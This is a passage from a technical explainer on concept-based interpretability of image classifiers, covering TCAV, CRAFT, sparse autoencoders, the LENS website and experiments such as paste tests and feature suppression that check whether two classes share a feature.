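For some properties, the analyst can avoid using a generator. Penzel and Denzler blended real images of coloured patches into photographs of melanomas, because such patches often appear beside harmless moles in a well-known collection of skin images. A ResNet-18 trained on photographs with this correlation changed its prediction from "melanoma" to "healthy" as the patch became more visible. They also photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and used CLIP to compare each picture with written names. The match with the correct name was best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. These photographs contain no errors from a generator, but turning a toy elephant also changes its outline and hides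 its trunk or tail, so "orientation" still combines several properties that further comparisons would have to separate.

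## Concepts and the links between classes

To edit one property at a time, an analyst has to name the property first. The alternative is to look inside the network for the features it has learned and work out how each one affects the class scores. The link argument starts from this second approach, and its premises are that two classes have similar concept vectors and that the similarity reflects one feature. Whether either premise holds depends partly on how the analyst obtained the vectors.

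### Where concept vectors come from

Concept vectors are directions in activation space. A single neuron, one of the numbers that make up an activation, may respond to several unrelated patterns. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* gives this as a reason for working with directions instead.

One way to find such a direction starts from labelled examples. TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", dates from 2018, and Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, set out the calculation. For stripes and zebras it runs as follows:

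1. Collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network as far as a chosen layer and record the activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which separates the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped pictures.
4. For each photograph that the network labels "zebra", calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activation $a$ moves in the direction of $v$:

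$$S = \nabla z_{\text{zebra}}(a)\cdot v$$

5. Summarise the results. The usual TCAV score is the share of photographs for which $S$ is positive, while Brown and Kvinge use the average of $S$.
6. Repeat the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, and check that the score for stripes stands out.

A positive $S$ means that moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. It does not measure how striped the photograph is. A high TCAV score also does not establish that the property matters to the network. Goyal and colleagues found that TCAV gave colour the maximum score in a network whose predictions ignored it.

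TCAV can test a concept only if someone has collected pictures of it. Two later methods, ACE and CRAFT, extract concepts from a class's own photographs. ACE cuts the photographs into segments, fills the space around each segment with a baseline value, and clusters the resulting activations. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept vector. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) points out that the filling may bias the concepts, much as it biases erasing experiments. CRAFT therefore uses rectangular crops enlarged to full size, because modern classifiers have usually been trained on such crops.

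CRAFT takes its crops from the photographs that the network assigns to a class, regardless of how people labeled them, because the aim is to describe the network's own category. For "chain saw", the concepts appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The researchers chose these names by interpreting the crops, since the calculation produces only vectors.

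### One equation for several methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that these methods solve versions of one problem. Let $A$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ crops and one column for each of the $p$ numbers in an activation. The task is to find $k$ concept vectors, the columns of $V$, and a table $U$ of strengths such that

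$$A \approx UV^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \text{or for a single crop} \qquad a \approx u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_kv_k$$

Each strength $u_i$ measures how much of concept $i$ the crop contains. The methods differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be.

| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering (ACE) | One concept per crop | A crop with a dog's face and snow counts as one or the other |
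| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Vectors at right angles | Reconstructs activations well, but may miss a feature that every photograph contains |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers in $U$ or $V$ | Concepts can only add up, which favours recognisable parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes $U$, with few non-zero strengths per activation | Allows a very large set of concepts, few of them active at once |

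PCA can miss a concept that appears in every image of a class, because it finds the directions in which the activations vary most. If every photograph of a dog shows a head, for example, the head may not appear among the concepts.

ACE and CRAFT extract a separate set of vectors for each class. A sparse autoencoder can instead learn one large set from all kinds of images, with many more vectors than an activation has dimensions. An analyst can then check whether a single vector affects two class scores without first matching, for example, a tiger vector to a zebra vector.

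However, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) finds that sparse autoencoders for vision models often split a concept over several vectors. The map of where "grass" is active then has holes in the middle of a lawn, because neighbouring patches activate different vectors for grass. This happens partly because the training treats each patch as independent of the patches around it. When the researchers changed the training to take neighbours into account, the autoencoders recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data, though they reconstructed fine detail less accurately. If two classes both depend on grass but through different vectors, an analyst who compares them vector by vector will miss the link.

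### What a concept adds to a class score

A concept can help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the label. Fel and colleagues give the example of photographs of St Bernards, where grass may be prominent in the activations but play little part in the classification. Researchers therefore have to measure a concept's importance after finding it.

This is simplest at the last layer before the class scores, where each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $z_k = w_k\cdot a + b_k$. Here $w_k$ is the vector of weights for class $k$. Replacing $a$ with the sum of its concepts gives

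$$z_k = b_k + \sum_i u_i\,(v_i\cdot w_k) + r\cdot w_k$$

where $r$ is whatever part of the activation the concepts fail to reconstruct. Concept $i$ therefore adds

$$u_i\,(v_i\cdot w_k)$$

to the score of class $k$. Suppose a concept has strength $u = 2$ and vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. For a class with weights (1.5, 0.5), the product $v\cdot w$ is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, and the concept adds 2.6 to the score. For a class with weights (−0.5, 1), the product is 0.5 and the concept adds 1.0.

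Setting a concept's strength to zero removes exactly this amount, so the formula also gives the effect of erasing the concept. Fel and colleagues prove that at this layer several attribution methods, including *RISE* and erasing concepts one at a time, rank the concepts in the same order. They also prove that this order is the best possible on versions of the deletion and insertion tests that remove or add concepts instead of pixels. With pixels, the choice of attribution method and baseline could reverse a ranking, but this is much less of a problem here because the scores are linear and the baseline is always zero strength.

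The formula also shows that TCAV ignores the concept's strength $u$ at the last layer. The gradient of $z_k$ there is $w_k$ for every photograph, so $S$ is always $v\cdot w_k$. The share of photographs with a positive $S$ is therefore either 0 or 1, and a zebra behind a wall counts as much as one in full view. Multiplying $S$ by $u$ accounts for how strongly the concept appears in each photograph.

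In earlier layers the scores are no longer a weighted sum, and Fel and colleagues warn that gradients become noisier in layers further from the output. CRAFT multiplies all the concept strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the resulting variation in the score is due to each concept, including its interactions with others. These values, called Sobol indices, are never negative, so they can't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

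The residual $r$ is the main caveat at the last layer. Non-negative factorisation left a relative error of 0.57 in the activations of a ResNet-50, and even PCA left 0.54. The individual contributions add up exactly for the reconstructed activation, but they leave out much of the real one.

### Espresso, handles and the LENS website

The Serre Lab's *LENS Project* is a website that applies these methods to a ResNet-50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It uses CRAFT at the last layer before the scores and shows the top ten concepts for each class. It illustrates each concept with crops that contain a lot of it and with an artificial image generated to activate it strongly.

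The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. The website describes the handle as a bias. When Fel and colleagues sorted the photographs by their most important concept, the most common was coffee in the cup, and a smaller group had the handle as the most important.

Whether the handle counts as a bias depends on what the label "espresso" covers. Salient ImageNet, a collection of human judgements about features that networks use, includes five people's answers about a feature for the espresso class. Three mention a handle and a fourth mentions the cup. Two classed the feature as part of the main object and three as a separate object. One of those three explained that the main object is the espresso itself. The five largely agree on what the feature is, but disagree about whether an espresso includes its cup. Measuring the network more precisely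 would not resolve that disagreement. It would be more useful to know whether the network still recognises espresso in a glass, and whether it labels a cup of tea "espresso" because of the handle.

LENS measures a concept's importance to a class as the percentage it contributes to the sum of the class scores over all the photographs that the network assigns to that class. For example, three photographs classified as espresso might have espresso scores of 12, 10 and 8, to which the handle contributes 6, 3 and 0. The handle's importance is then 9 out of 30, or 30%, although one photograph has no handle in it.

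The 30% is the handle's share of the total contribution, not the share of photographs that show a handle or of labels that would change without it. Removing the handle might change no labels if "espresso" still scored higher than the other classes. When some contributions are negative, the percentages for the positive ones can add up to more than 100%. For example, contributions of 8, 6 and −4 add up to 10, so the first two concepts would account for 80% and 60% of the total.

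The website highlights a concept as important only if it ranks first in at least ten photographs. By this rule the basenji, an African hunting dog, has five important concepts. The website would not highlight a concept that ranked second in every photograph of a class, even if it contributed almost as much as the top concept each time.

LENS also identifies similar concepts across classes. It lists 25 between Siberian husky and other classes, and Serre Lab's *Basenji (253)* lists 32 for the basenji. These are concept links in the sense of the first premise. The counts don't establish that the network confuses huskies with the other classes or relies on the same evidence for both.

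### Three measures of a link

Analysts use at least three different numbers to describe how a concept connects two classes. The first is the similarity between a concept vector from class A and one from class B. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v_A\cdot v_B}{\|v_A\|\,\|v_B\|}$$

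Alignment uses the same formula to compare a concept with the weights of a class:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{v\cdot w_k}{\|v\|\,\|w_k\|}$$

The third number is a concept's contribution to the margin, $z_A - z_B$:

$$\text{margin contribution} = u\,\big(v\cdot w_A - v\cdot w_B\big)$$

According to Serre Lab's *LENS Method*, the website uses cosines to compare concepts with each other (similarity) and with classes (alignment). Similarity involves no class weights, so it can't show how either concept affects a class's score. Alignment shows whether a concept raises or lowers the score, but it ignores the strength $u$. A snow concept may therefore be closely aligned with "Siberian husky" and still add nothing to the husky score of a photograph taken on a beach.

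Only the margin contribution concerns the choice between two classes, and it can differ greatly from the contributions to the separate scores. Take two concepts in the same photograph:

| | Added to score A | Added to score B | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Second concept | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Removing the first concept lowers both scores by almost the same amount, so it barely affects the choice between the classes, even though the concept would top a list of important concepts for either class. The second concept adds far less to score A but affects the margin between the scores more than seven times as much.

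This is a serious problem for the link argument. Its third premise is that both scores depend on the shared feature, and its conclusion is that changing the feature will change the choice between A and B. But the more evenly two classes share a feature, the less it helps the network tell them apart, so for the first concept the conclusion is nearly false even though the premise is true.

### Beagles and foxhounds

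*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) ranks concepts by their effect on the margin between a class and a chosen alternative. The method uses non-negative factorisation to extract ten concepts for the class at the last layer of a ResNet-50. It then calculates each concept's contribution to the margin with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from zero strength to the actual strengths. Because the margin is linear at this layer, the result for each concept equals the margin contribution in the formula above.

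Splitting the result into its effects on the two scores shows what kind of evidence the concept provides. Shared evidence moves both scores in the same direction, one-sided evidence mainly moves one, and contrastive evidence raises one while lowering the other.

The main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, two similar dogs that the network often confuses. Concept 9 is important for "beagle" in general but does much less to distinguish the two breeds. Concept 2 favours "English foxhound", although it comes from photographs that the network labelled "beagle", so an ordinary ranking would have presented it as a feature of beagles.

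Several concepts that strongly raise the beagle score also raise the foxhound score, so their effects partly cancel when the two classes are compared. More of the beagle concepts clearly favour "beagle" when the alternative is the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often. Visser and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the network makes more mistakes with foxhounds. The explanation is reasonable, but two pairs of classes are not much evidence for it.

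They also tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes. For each pair, they removed the two top-ranked concepts from the activations and measured how far the margin moved in the predicted direction. It moved further than when they removed random concepts. The rankings' advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the alternative class.

The researchers remove a concept by subtracting the part of the activation that points along its vector. If neither the activation nor the vector contains negative numbers, this arithmetic means the margin must move in the direction the formula predicts. The size of the movement is more informative, because the vectors overlap and the factorisation does not reconstruct the activations perfectly. But neither the direction nor the size tests whether a concept corresponds to anything a person would recognise, such as the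 shape of the ears.

In a further experiment, Visser and colleagues compared the change in the margin between two classes with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. Let $\Delta_{\text{fine}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{group}}$ be the sizes of these changes after removing the two leading concepts. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is

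$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fine}}}{\Delta_{\text{fine}}+\Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both contrasts changed equally. For beagles and foxhounds, removing the concepts also changed the contrast between dogs and other classes, so even the concepts that best separate the two breeds are partly evidence for dogs in general. Specificity tended to be higher when the alternative class was less closely related to the target class, and this held across the 12 target classes tested.

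The method depends on which class supplies the concepts. A feature of foxhounds that never appears in photographs labelled "beagle" won't be among the beagle's ten concepts, however much it affects the margin. Visser and colleagues propose shared sets of concepts, such as those from sparse autoencoders, as a next step.

### How much similarity is enough?

The first premise of the link argument looks like a simple measurement. But "similar" needs a threshold, and the obvious choices can mislead.

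Take the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436). Both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.9, which most people would call high. Now suppose a class has the weights (0.3, −1). The first vector adds 0.3 to the class score for each unit of strength. The second adds

$$0.9\times0.3 + 0.436\times(-1) = -0.166$$

so it lowers the same score. The two vectors have most of their length in common, but the class weights respond strongly to the part in which they differ. For two vectors of length 1 and similarity $c$, the effects per unit of strength can differ by as much as $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times the length of the class weights. That factor is 0.45 at a similarity of 0.9 and still 0.14 at 0.99. A real network need not come close to the limit, but an analyst can easily check by multiplying both vectors by the class weights.

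Similarity scores are also hard to interpret because vectors from CRAFT contain no negative numbers. Their similarity can never fall below zero, and even unrelated vectors can score quite high. If each vector consisted of many random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, two such vectors would have a similarity of about 0.75. If a random half of the numbers in each were zero, it would be about 0.38. A similarity of 0.7 might therefore be remarkable for one set of concepts but not for another.

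The remedy is to measure the similarity between classes that have no obvious connection, such as huskies and teapots, and set the threshold well above the usual result. The threshold also has to account for the number of comparisons. With ten concepts in each of 1,000 classes, LENS has 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 possible pairs between a husky concept and a concept from another class. If one unrelated pair in 4,000 passed the threshold by chance, the husky would still have about 25 similar concepts. Serre Lab's explanation of the method defines the similarity but gives no threshold, so the count of 25 is hard to interpret by itself.

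The names of the linked classes would be more informative than their number. Other dog classes make up about 12% of the husky's possible partners, so about three of 25 links would be to dogs by chance. If 20 of the links were to dogs, chance would be a very poor explanation, although the links could still come from something that photographs of dogs have in common.

### One feature, or something else in common

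Even vectors that pass a well-chosen threshold may not reflect a single feature. Suppose that tiger and impala each have a concept vector and that the network represents stripes, grass and horns separately, in that order. Every tiger crop contains some stripes and twice as much grass, while every impala crop contains some horns and twice as much grass. The factorisation has no examples that would let it separate the animal from the grass, so it may produce one mixed vector for each class:

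$$v_{\text{tiger}} = (1, 2, 0), \qquad v_{\text{impala}} = (0, 2, 1), \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The similarity between the two concepts comes entirely from the grass, but an analyst who looks at the crops might name the first "stripes" and the second "horns" and wonder why the network treats them as alike.

Real concepts often include the surroundings. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts seem to be dirt and ski trousers, which people wear while clearing snow. If the class "ski" had a similar vector, the link would be about clothing rather than any resemblance between skis and shovels. The second premise might well be true, since the network could have one feature for winter trousers, but an analyst who expected a link between the objects would misname the link.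 An analyst can check for this by extracting the vectors again from photographs of the same objects in different surroundings and seeing whether the similarity remains.

The factorisation can also merge distinct features into one concept. Fel and colleagues note that activations for the same class tend to become more alike towards the end of a network, so distinct concepts blend together. CRAFT may be able to separate them by taking the 10% of crops in which a concept is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. If a shared "dog" concept splits into fur and ears for one breed but collar and grass for another, the original similarity did not come from a single shared feature.

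The vectors may also change with the choice of photographs. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues repeatedly extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images from a class and matched each concept with its closest counterpart in the other subsets. The table gives their measure of instability, which is based on cosine similarity and averaged over ten ImageNet classes, so lower figures are better.

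| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| K-means (as in ACE) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Non-negative factorisation (as in CRAFT) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

These figures may be one minus the similarity, which would fit the direction of the scale. If so, two extractions of the same concept from the ResNet-50 by non-negative factorisation had an average similarity of about 0.86, and a threshold of 0.9 would often fail to match a concept with itself. PCA would do much worse, so a link based on a single PCA run deserves little trust.

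K-means is the most stable method here but also the most restrictive, because it allows only one concept per crop. A stable concept can still be part of a shared background. If almost every photograph of a tiger contains grass, grass will turn up in every subset.

Labelled examples avoid the problems of factorisation, since an analyst can build one "stripes" vector and apply it to both tigers and zebras. The two classes then share a vector by construction, and the second premise depends on whether that vector represents stripes. But Brown and Kvinge found that small, deliberate changes to the example pictures can greatly alter TCAV scores. Such changes can make stripes look unimportant for zebras, and corgis important for honeycombs, without altering the network or the photographs it is classifying. Random noise in the example pictures also shifted the scores. An analyst should at least repeat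 the test with several independent sets of examples and check where they came from.

### Links between layers

Some published diagrams of linked concepts show connections between layers of a network rather than between classes. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) map how concepts in early layers contribute to concepts in later layers, usually for one class at a time. They find the concepts at each layer by clustering, and measure the connections with a version of TCAV in which the output is a later concept instead of a class score.

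Their example is the class "tow truck" in VGG16, an older convolutional network. In the middle layers, a concept for wheels and one for patches of asphalt feed into a third that looks like a wheel on a road. At the last layer they examined, the class score depends strongly on both the truck itself and the background, including road, trees, people and the car being towed.

A line in such a diagram means that one concept helps to produce another. A link between husky and basenji in LENS means only that two vectors at the same layer point in nearly the same direction. Together, the two kinds of link can help show whether two classes share a single feature. If the late concepts for both classes are similar and also depend on the same earlier concepts, a shared feature is more likely. Different earlier concepts make it less likely but don't rule it out, because a network may have one late feature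 for "wheeled vehicle" that responds to tyres in one photograph and to headlights in another.

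## Experiments that test a link between classes

The link argument ends with the causal claims that both class scores depend on a shared feature and that changing this feature changes the choice between the classes. An analyst can turn these claims into a testable prediction.

Suppose a concept appears to favour class B over class A. The analyst takes photographs of A and makes two altered versions of each, $x_c$ with the concept added and $x_r$ with an irrelevant change of the same size. The link predicts that, on average,

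$$z_A(x_c)-z_B(x_c)\;<\;z_A(x_r)-z_B(x_r)$$

For example, a photograph of a grey whale might start with scores of 9 for "grey whale" and 5 for "great white shark". If the irrelevant change gives 8 and 5, a margin of 3, and the added concept gives 7 and 8, a margin of −1, the prediction holds. Compared with the irrelevant change, the concept also lowered the whale score by 1 and raised the shark score by 3, so both scores depend on it, as premise 3 requires.

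### Paste tests

In a paste test, the analyst adds a small picture to a photograph and records how the class scores change. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues used such tests on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest.

They first made a map of the network's activations. They ran a million training photographs through the network and took the activation at one random position in each. A program arranged these activations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. The researchers then laid a grid over the arrangement, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an icon for each average, an artificial image that would produce roughly that activation. They also estimated how much each activation $h$ adds to the score of class $k$:

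$$h\cdot\nabla_h z_k$$

In a comparison of two classes, each icon's position shows the difference between its two estimates. The farther an icon is from the centre, the more it should matter to the choice between the classes.

In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one icon on the scuba side was round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". The researchers suspected that the network uses the same feature to detect locomotives and divers' air tanks. They pasted a picture resembling the icon into a photograph labelled "snorkel", and the scores moved towards "scuba diver".

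In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one icon on the shark side seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball". Testing only the large baseball and recording only the top label would have missed the effect on the shark class, so it helps to record the margin at several sizes.

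The baseball is good evidence because the prediction was so unlikely. Unlike teeth, baseballs would not be an obvious guess for someone comparing whales with sharks. However, a baseball adds curves, white leather and a sharp edge to the photograph. The test does not establish which of these caused the change, or whether the effect passed through the feature in the icon. A follow-up could paste in the baseball while holding that feature at its original value. If the feature carries the effect, most of the shift towards "shark" should disappear.

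Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan did less to weaken the original label. Noodles were on the wok side when the researchers compared "frying pan" with "wok", but their icon was closer to the centre of the plot, which had already indicated a smaller effect. The choice between the classes depends on how much more noodles support "wok" than "frying pan", even though a person may think of them as typical of woks.

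The noodle result also shows why an analyst should write down the expected size of an effect before the test. Otherwise, the analyst can too easily count a large shift as confirmation and explain away a small one. The researchers suspect that the training set contained more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. An analyst could check this by counting the photographs, but not with a paste test.

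For each comparison, the researchers tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the target class in about two-fifths of the photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. To check whether a patch worked only by hiding evidence for the original class, they also compared it with a patch of random noise. Choosing the best corner and size gives a patch several chances to change the label, so a fair comparison also uses the best corner and size for the noise.

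*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that adversarial patches, which a computer optimises to force a chosen label, work far more reliably than patches suggested by the map. The researchers tested only one network. For some pairs of classes, they found no promising patch on the map, and some icons had no effect when pasted. The success rate therefore applies only to comparisons where the map had suggested a promising patch, and the rate for concept links in general is probably lower.

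### Images built from crops

A person had to choose the baseball, but Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) automate the choice in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. They extract six concepts from up to 60 photographs that a network assigns to a class. For each concept, they find the crop whose activation is most similar to the concept vector, then stack the six crops into one picture. If the concepts support the class, the network should assign the stack to that class.

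A single crop from a photograph of the class might be enough to produce the label, so the researchers repeated the test using only photographs that the network labels as something else. For "basketball", the crops came from images that the network labels "balloon", "racket", "volleyball" (two images), "wooden spoon" and "rugby ball", and it labelled the stack of crops "basketball". The table gives the share of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for which the test worked, using concepts from the last convolutional layer. The robust network had extra training to resist adversarial changes.

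| Network | Crops from any photograph | Crops only from photographs with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 42.9% |

With concepts from an earlier layer, the ordinary ResNet-50 managed only 56.3% and 30.0%.

The high figures for the last layer are not very surprising, because a ResNet averages the activations at all positions of this layer before it calculates the class scores. Crops whose activations each support "basketball" should therefore also support it when combined, provided they produce similar activations outside their original photographs. The test confirms that they often do. It does not check whether a person would name the concepts correctly, and Herdt and Otero Baguer note that the method can also generate adversarial images.

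The concepts that support a class may not separate it from similar classes. In the robust ResNet-50, the concepts for "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" were mostly noses, eyes and ears, and they looked almost the same for both breeds. The malamute stack received a probability of 0.14 for "malamute", against 0.16 for "husky" and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog".

Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore trained a linear classifier to separate activations that support "malamute" from those that support "husky", and extracted a new set of six concepts from the malamute side. The new stack scored 0.50 for "malamute". Three of its concepts had not appeared before: dogs' feet on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads.

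A dog's breed has nothing to do with whether a person stands beside it, so this suggested a bias that the researchers could test. They pasted a person into the bottom right corner of 60 photographs that the network labelled "husky". As a control, they filled the same area with zeros. The table gives the average probabilities and their ratio.

| Version | Husky | Malamute | Husky ÷ malamute |
|---|---|---|---|
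| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 | 1.86 |
| Person added | 0.265 | 0.265 | 1.00 |
| Zeros added | 0.342 | 0.189 | 1.81 |

The ratio is useful because softmax makes it depend only on the margin between the two classes:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{\,z_A-z_B}$$

This is exact for a single photograph but only a rough guide for averages. Even so, adding the person clearly had a much larger effect than hiding the corner, which barely changed the balance between the breeds. Adding the person removed the husky's entire lead.

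The main weakness is that the person came from a photograph that the network labels "malamute", so the crop may have included some grass or other evidence for that breed. Repeating the test with several people, some cut from husky photographs, would separate the effect of a person from the effect of that particular crop.

A link can also work in only one direction. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested a network that marks tumours in tissue images, and compared basal cell carcinoma with trichoblastoma, a benign tumour that looks similar. Masking the 20% of pixels that most favoured trichoblastoma raised the average prediction for carcinoma from 0.013 to 0.408. Masking the pixels that most favoured carcinoma lowered the predictions for both tumours. An analyst who wants to claim that a feature controls the choice between two classes should test images of both.

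### Removing concepts from photographs

A paste test shows that a concept can change a prediction. To find out whether the original prediction depended on a concept, the analyst has to remove it. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automate this for classifiers whose weights are inaccessible:

1. A language model that accepts images lists concepts in the photograph, such as "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw".
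2. A segmentation model outlines each concept, and the program discards any that it cannot outline.
3. An inpainting model removes one concept at a time and fills the gap.
4. The program runs the classifier on each edited image and records the fall in the score of the originally predicted class.
5. The program stores the results for a whole dataset in a graph, from which an analyst can retrieve the average effect of each concept on each class.

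The team tested OCCAM on 15,380 images from Broden, a collection with labelled objects, parts and materials. Removing a concept cut a ResNet-50's confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most influential concept in each image cut it by 94%. With a competing method that uses the network's activations, the drops were 44% and 84%.

Such large falls are hard to interpret without figures for random regions of the same size, since Russo's team excluded an outline only if it covered at least 99% of the image. In their macaw example, the concepts with the largest effects include "parrot" and "macaw", which probably cover the whole bird, so we would expect removing them to change the label. Removing the beak or the eye had little effect, and the generated explanation suggests that the classifier does not rely mainly on them. But the beak and the plumage may be duplicated evidence, as in the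 max classifier.

Russo and colleagues also checked for inpainting errors with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ. The distances were small (0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for another dataset), and the team concludes that the falls come from the missing concepts. Because the measure compares whole collections, it does not establish that each filled-in region is neutral for the classifier, so the problem of choosing a baseline remains.

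OCCAM's graph could reveal a concept link. If removing snow lowers the husky score in husky photographs and the malamute score in malamute photographs, both classes seem to depend on snow. This supports premise 3 but does not test the conclusion, because OCCAM records only the score of the predicted class. To test the conclusion, the analyst would also record how removing snow from each husky photograph changes the malamute score, which is easy because the classifier already returns that score.

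Removing concepts one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for minimal sets of concepts. Their definitions resemble those for sufficient and necessary pixels, but they erase concepts from the activations instead of erasing pixels from the image.

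Canizales and colleagues build concept vectors from text by passing captions about a concept through CLIP, averaging the results, and using a learned linear map to translate between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. They then look for sets of concepts that explain how the classifier handles a group of photographs, such as satellite images of lakes that it labels "pasture". To test a link between classes, an analyst can remove a necessary set, which should undo the mistaken "pasture" label, and check whether the new label is "lake" or something else.

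A behaviour can have thousands of different minimal sets, but in most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer sets covered every photograph. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more photographs than larger sets.

The search assumes that the classifier is monotonic with respect to concepts. With 300 concepts, checking fully that one concept is sufficient would take $2^{299}$ runs, one for each combination of the others, but under this assumption it takes only one. Canizales and colleagues give evidence that the assumption holds for the networks they tested, but it fails for pixels, so an analyst should also restore some random combinations of concepts as a check.

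Some of the sets are odd. "Fairy" and "coal" each appeared among the leading explanations for satellite images of annual crops, and one set for ships included "sausage". The classifier may rely on irrelevant features, or the vector for "sausage" may represent something else once translated into the classifier's activations. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the translation may be at fault for VGG19, whose explanations were the least plausible. The experiment tests whether a direction affects the prediction, so separate evidence is needed to show that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

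### Suppressing features inside the network

Sparse autoencoders allow a more selective change, to one feature at a time. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this to test hypotheses about vision transformers. They encode an activation as a list of feature strengths, decode it, and record what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They then change one strength, decode again, and add the missing part back. If $f_k$ is the original strength of feature $k$, $f_k'$ its new strength and $v_k$ its vector, the altered activation is

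$$x' = x + (f_k'-f_k)\,v_k$$

The reconstruction error cancels, so the change affects only the chosen feature's contribution at that layer.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP labels a bird "blue jay". A feature that is active on the wing also responds to blue feathers in other photographs. Suppressing it shifts the label towards "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage. This shift is what we would expect if the feature represents blue feathers, so it tests that interpretation better than a fall in confidence would.

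Stevens and colleagues also tested for side effects by suppressing the "sand" feature throughout an image in a second network, which labels every part of a scene. The network relabeled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels for other areas barely changed. Both results come from individual examples. Counting how often the blue jay result holds across many images, and comparing that with the effect of suppressing other active features, would show how dependable the method is.

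Sharma (2026) reports less encouraging counts in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on its final feature layer. For the experiment, Sharma chose eight features that a person could recognise, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and used the 50 image patches that activated each feature most.

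One test blurred either the patch or a 3 by 3 block of patches around it. The other suppressed the feature at all 49 positions in the layer and measured the change against the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction.

| Change | Fall in correct class's score | Fall in margin | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 block | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
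| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |

Blurring the image regions clearly mattered, but suppressing individual features had little effect. The difference was largest for a feature that mainly responds to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism. Blurring the block around the fairings changed 54% of the labels, compared with 6% for random blocks. Suppressing the feature left the average margin unchanged to three decimal places.

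Sharma attributes the result to the evidence being spread over several features and positions. A blur disrupts many features at once, whereas suppressing one leaves the others in place. The result also fits the tendency of sparse autoencoders to split one visual concept over several vectors. When testing a concept link, finding no effect from suppressing one shared feature is therefore weak evidence against premise 3. Sharma proposes suppressing groups of related features next, which would be a better test.

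The control for suppression also has a weakness. Suppressing a random feature had almost no effect, but a sparse autoencoder leaves most features at or near zero for any given patch, so setting one to zero usually changes little or nothing. A more demanding control would suppress a feature about as active as the one being tested.

### Editing one class and testing others

If several classes depend on one feature, changing how the network processes that feature in a photograph of one class should also affect the others. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), using a VGG16 that made mistakes on vehicles in snow. They replaced the road in one photograph of a police van with the texture of snow, then edited the network to process the snow as it had processed the road.

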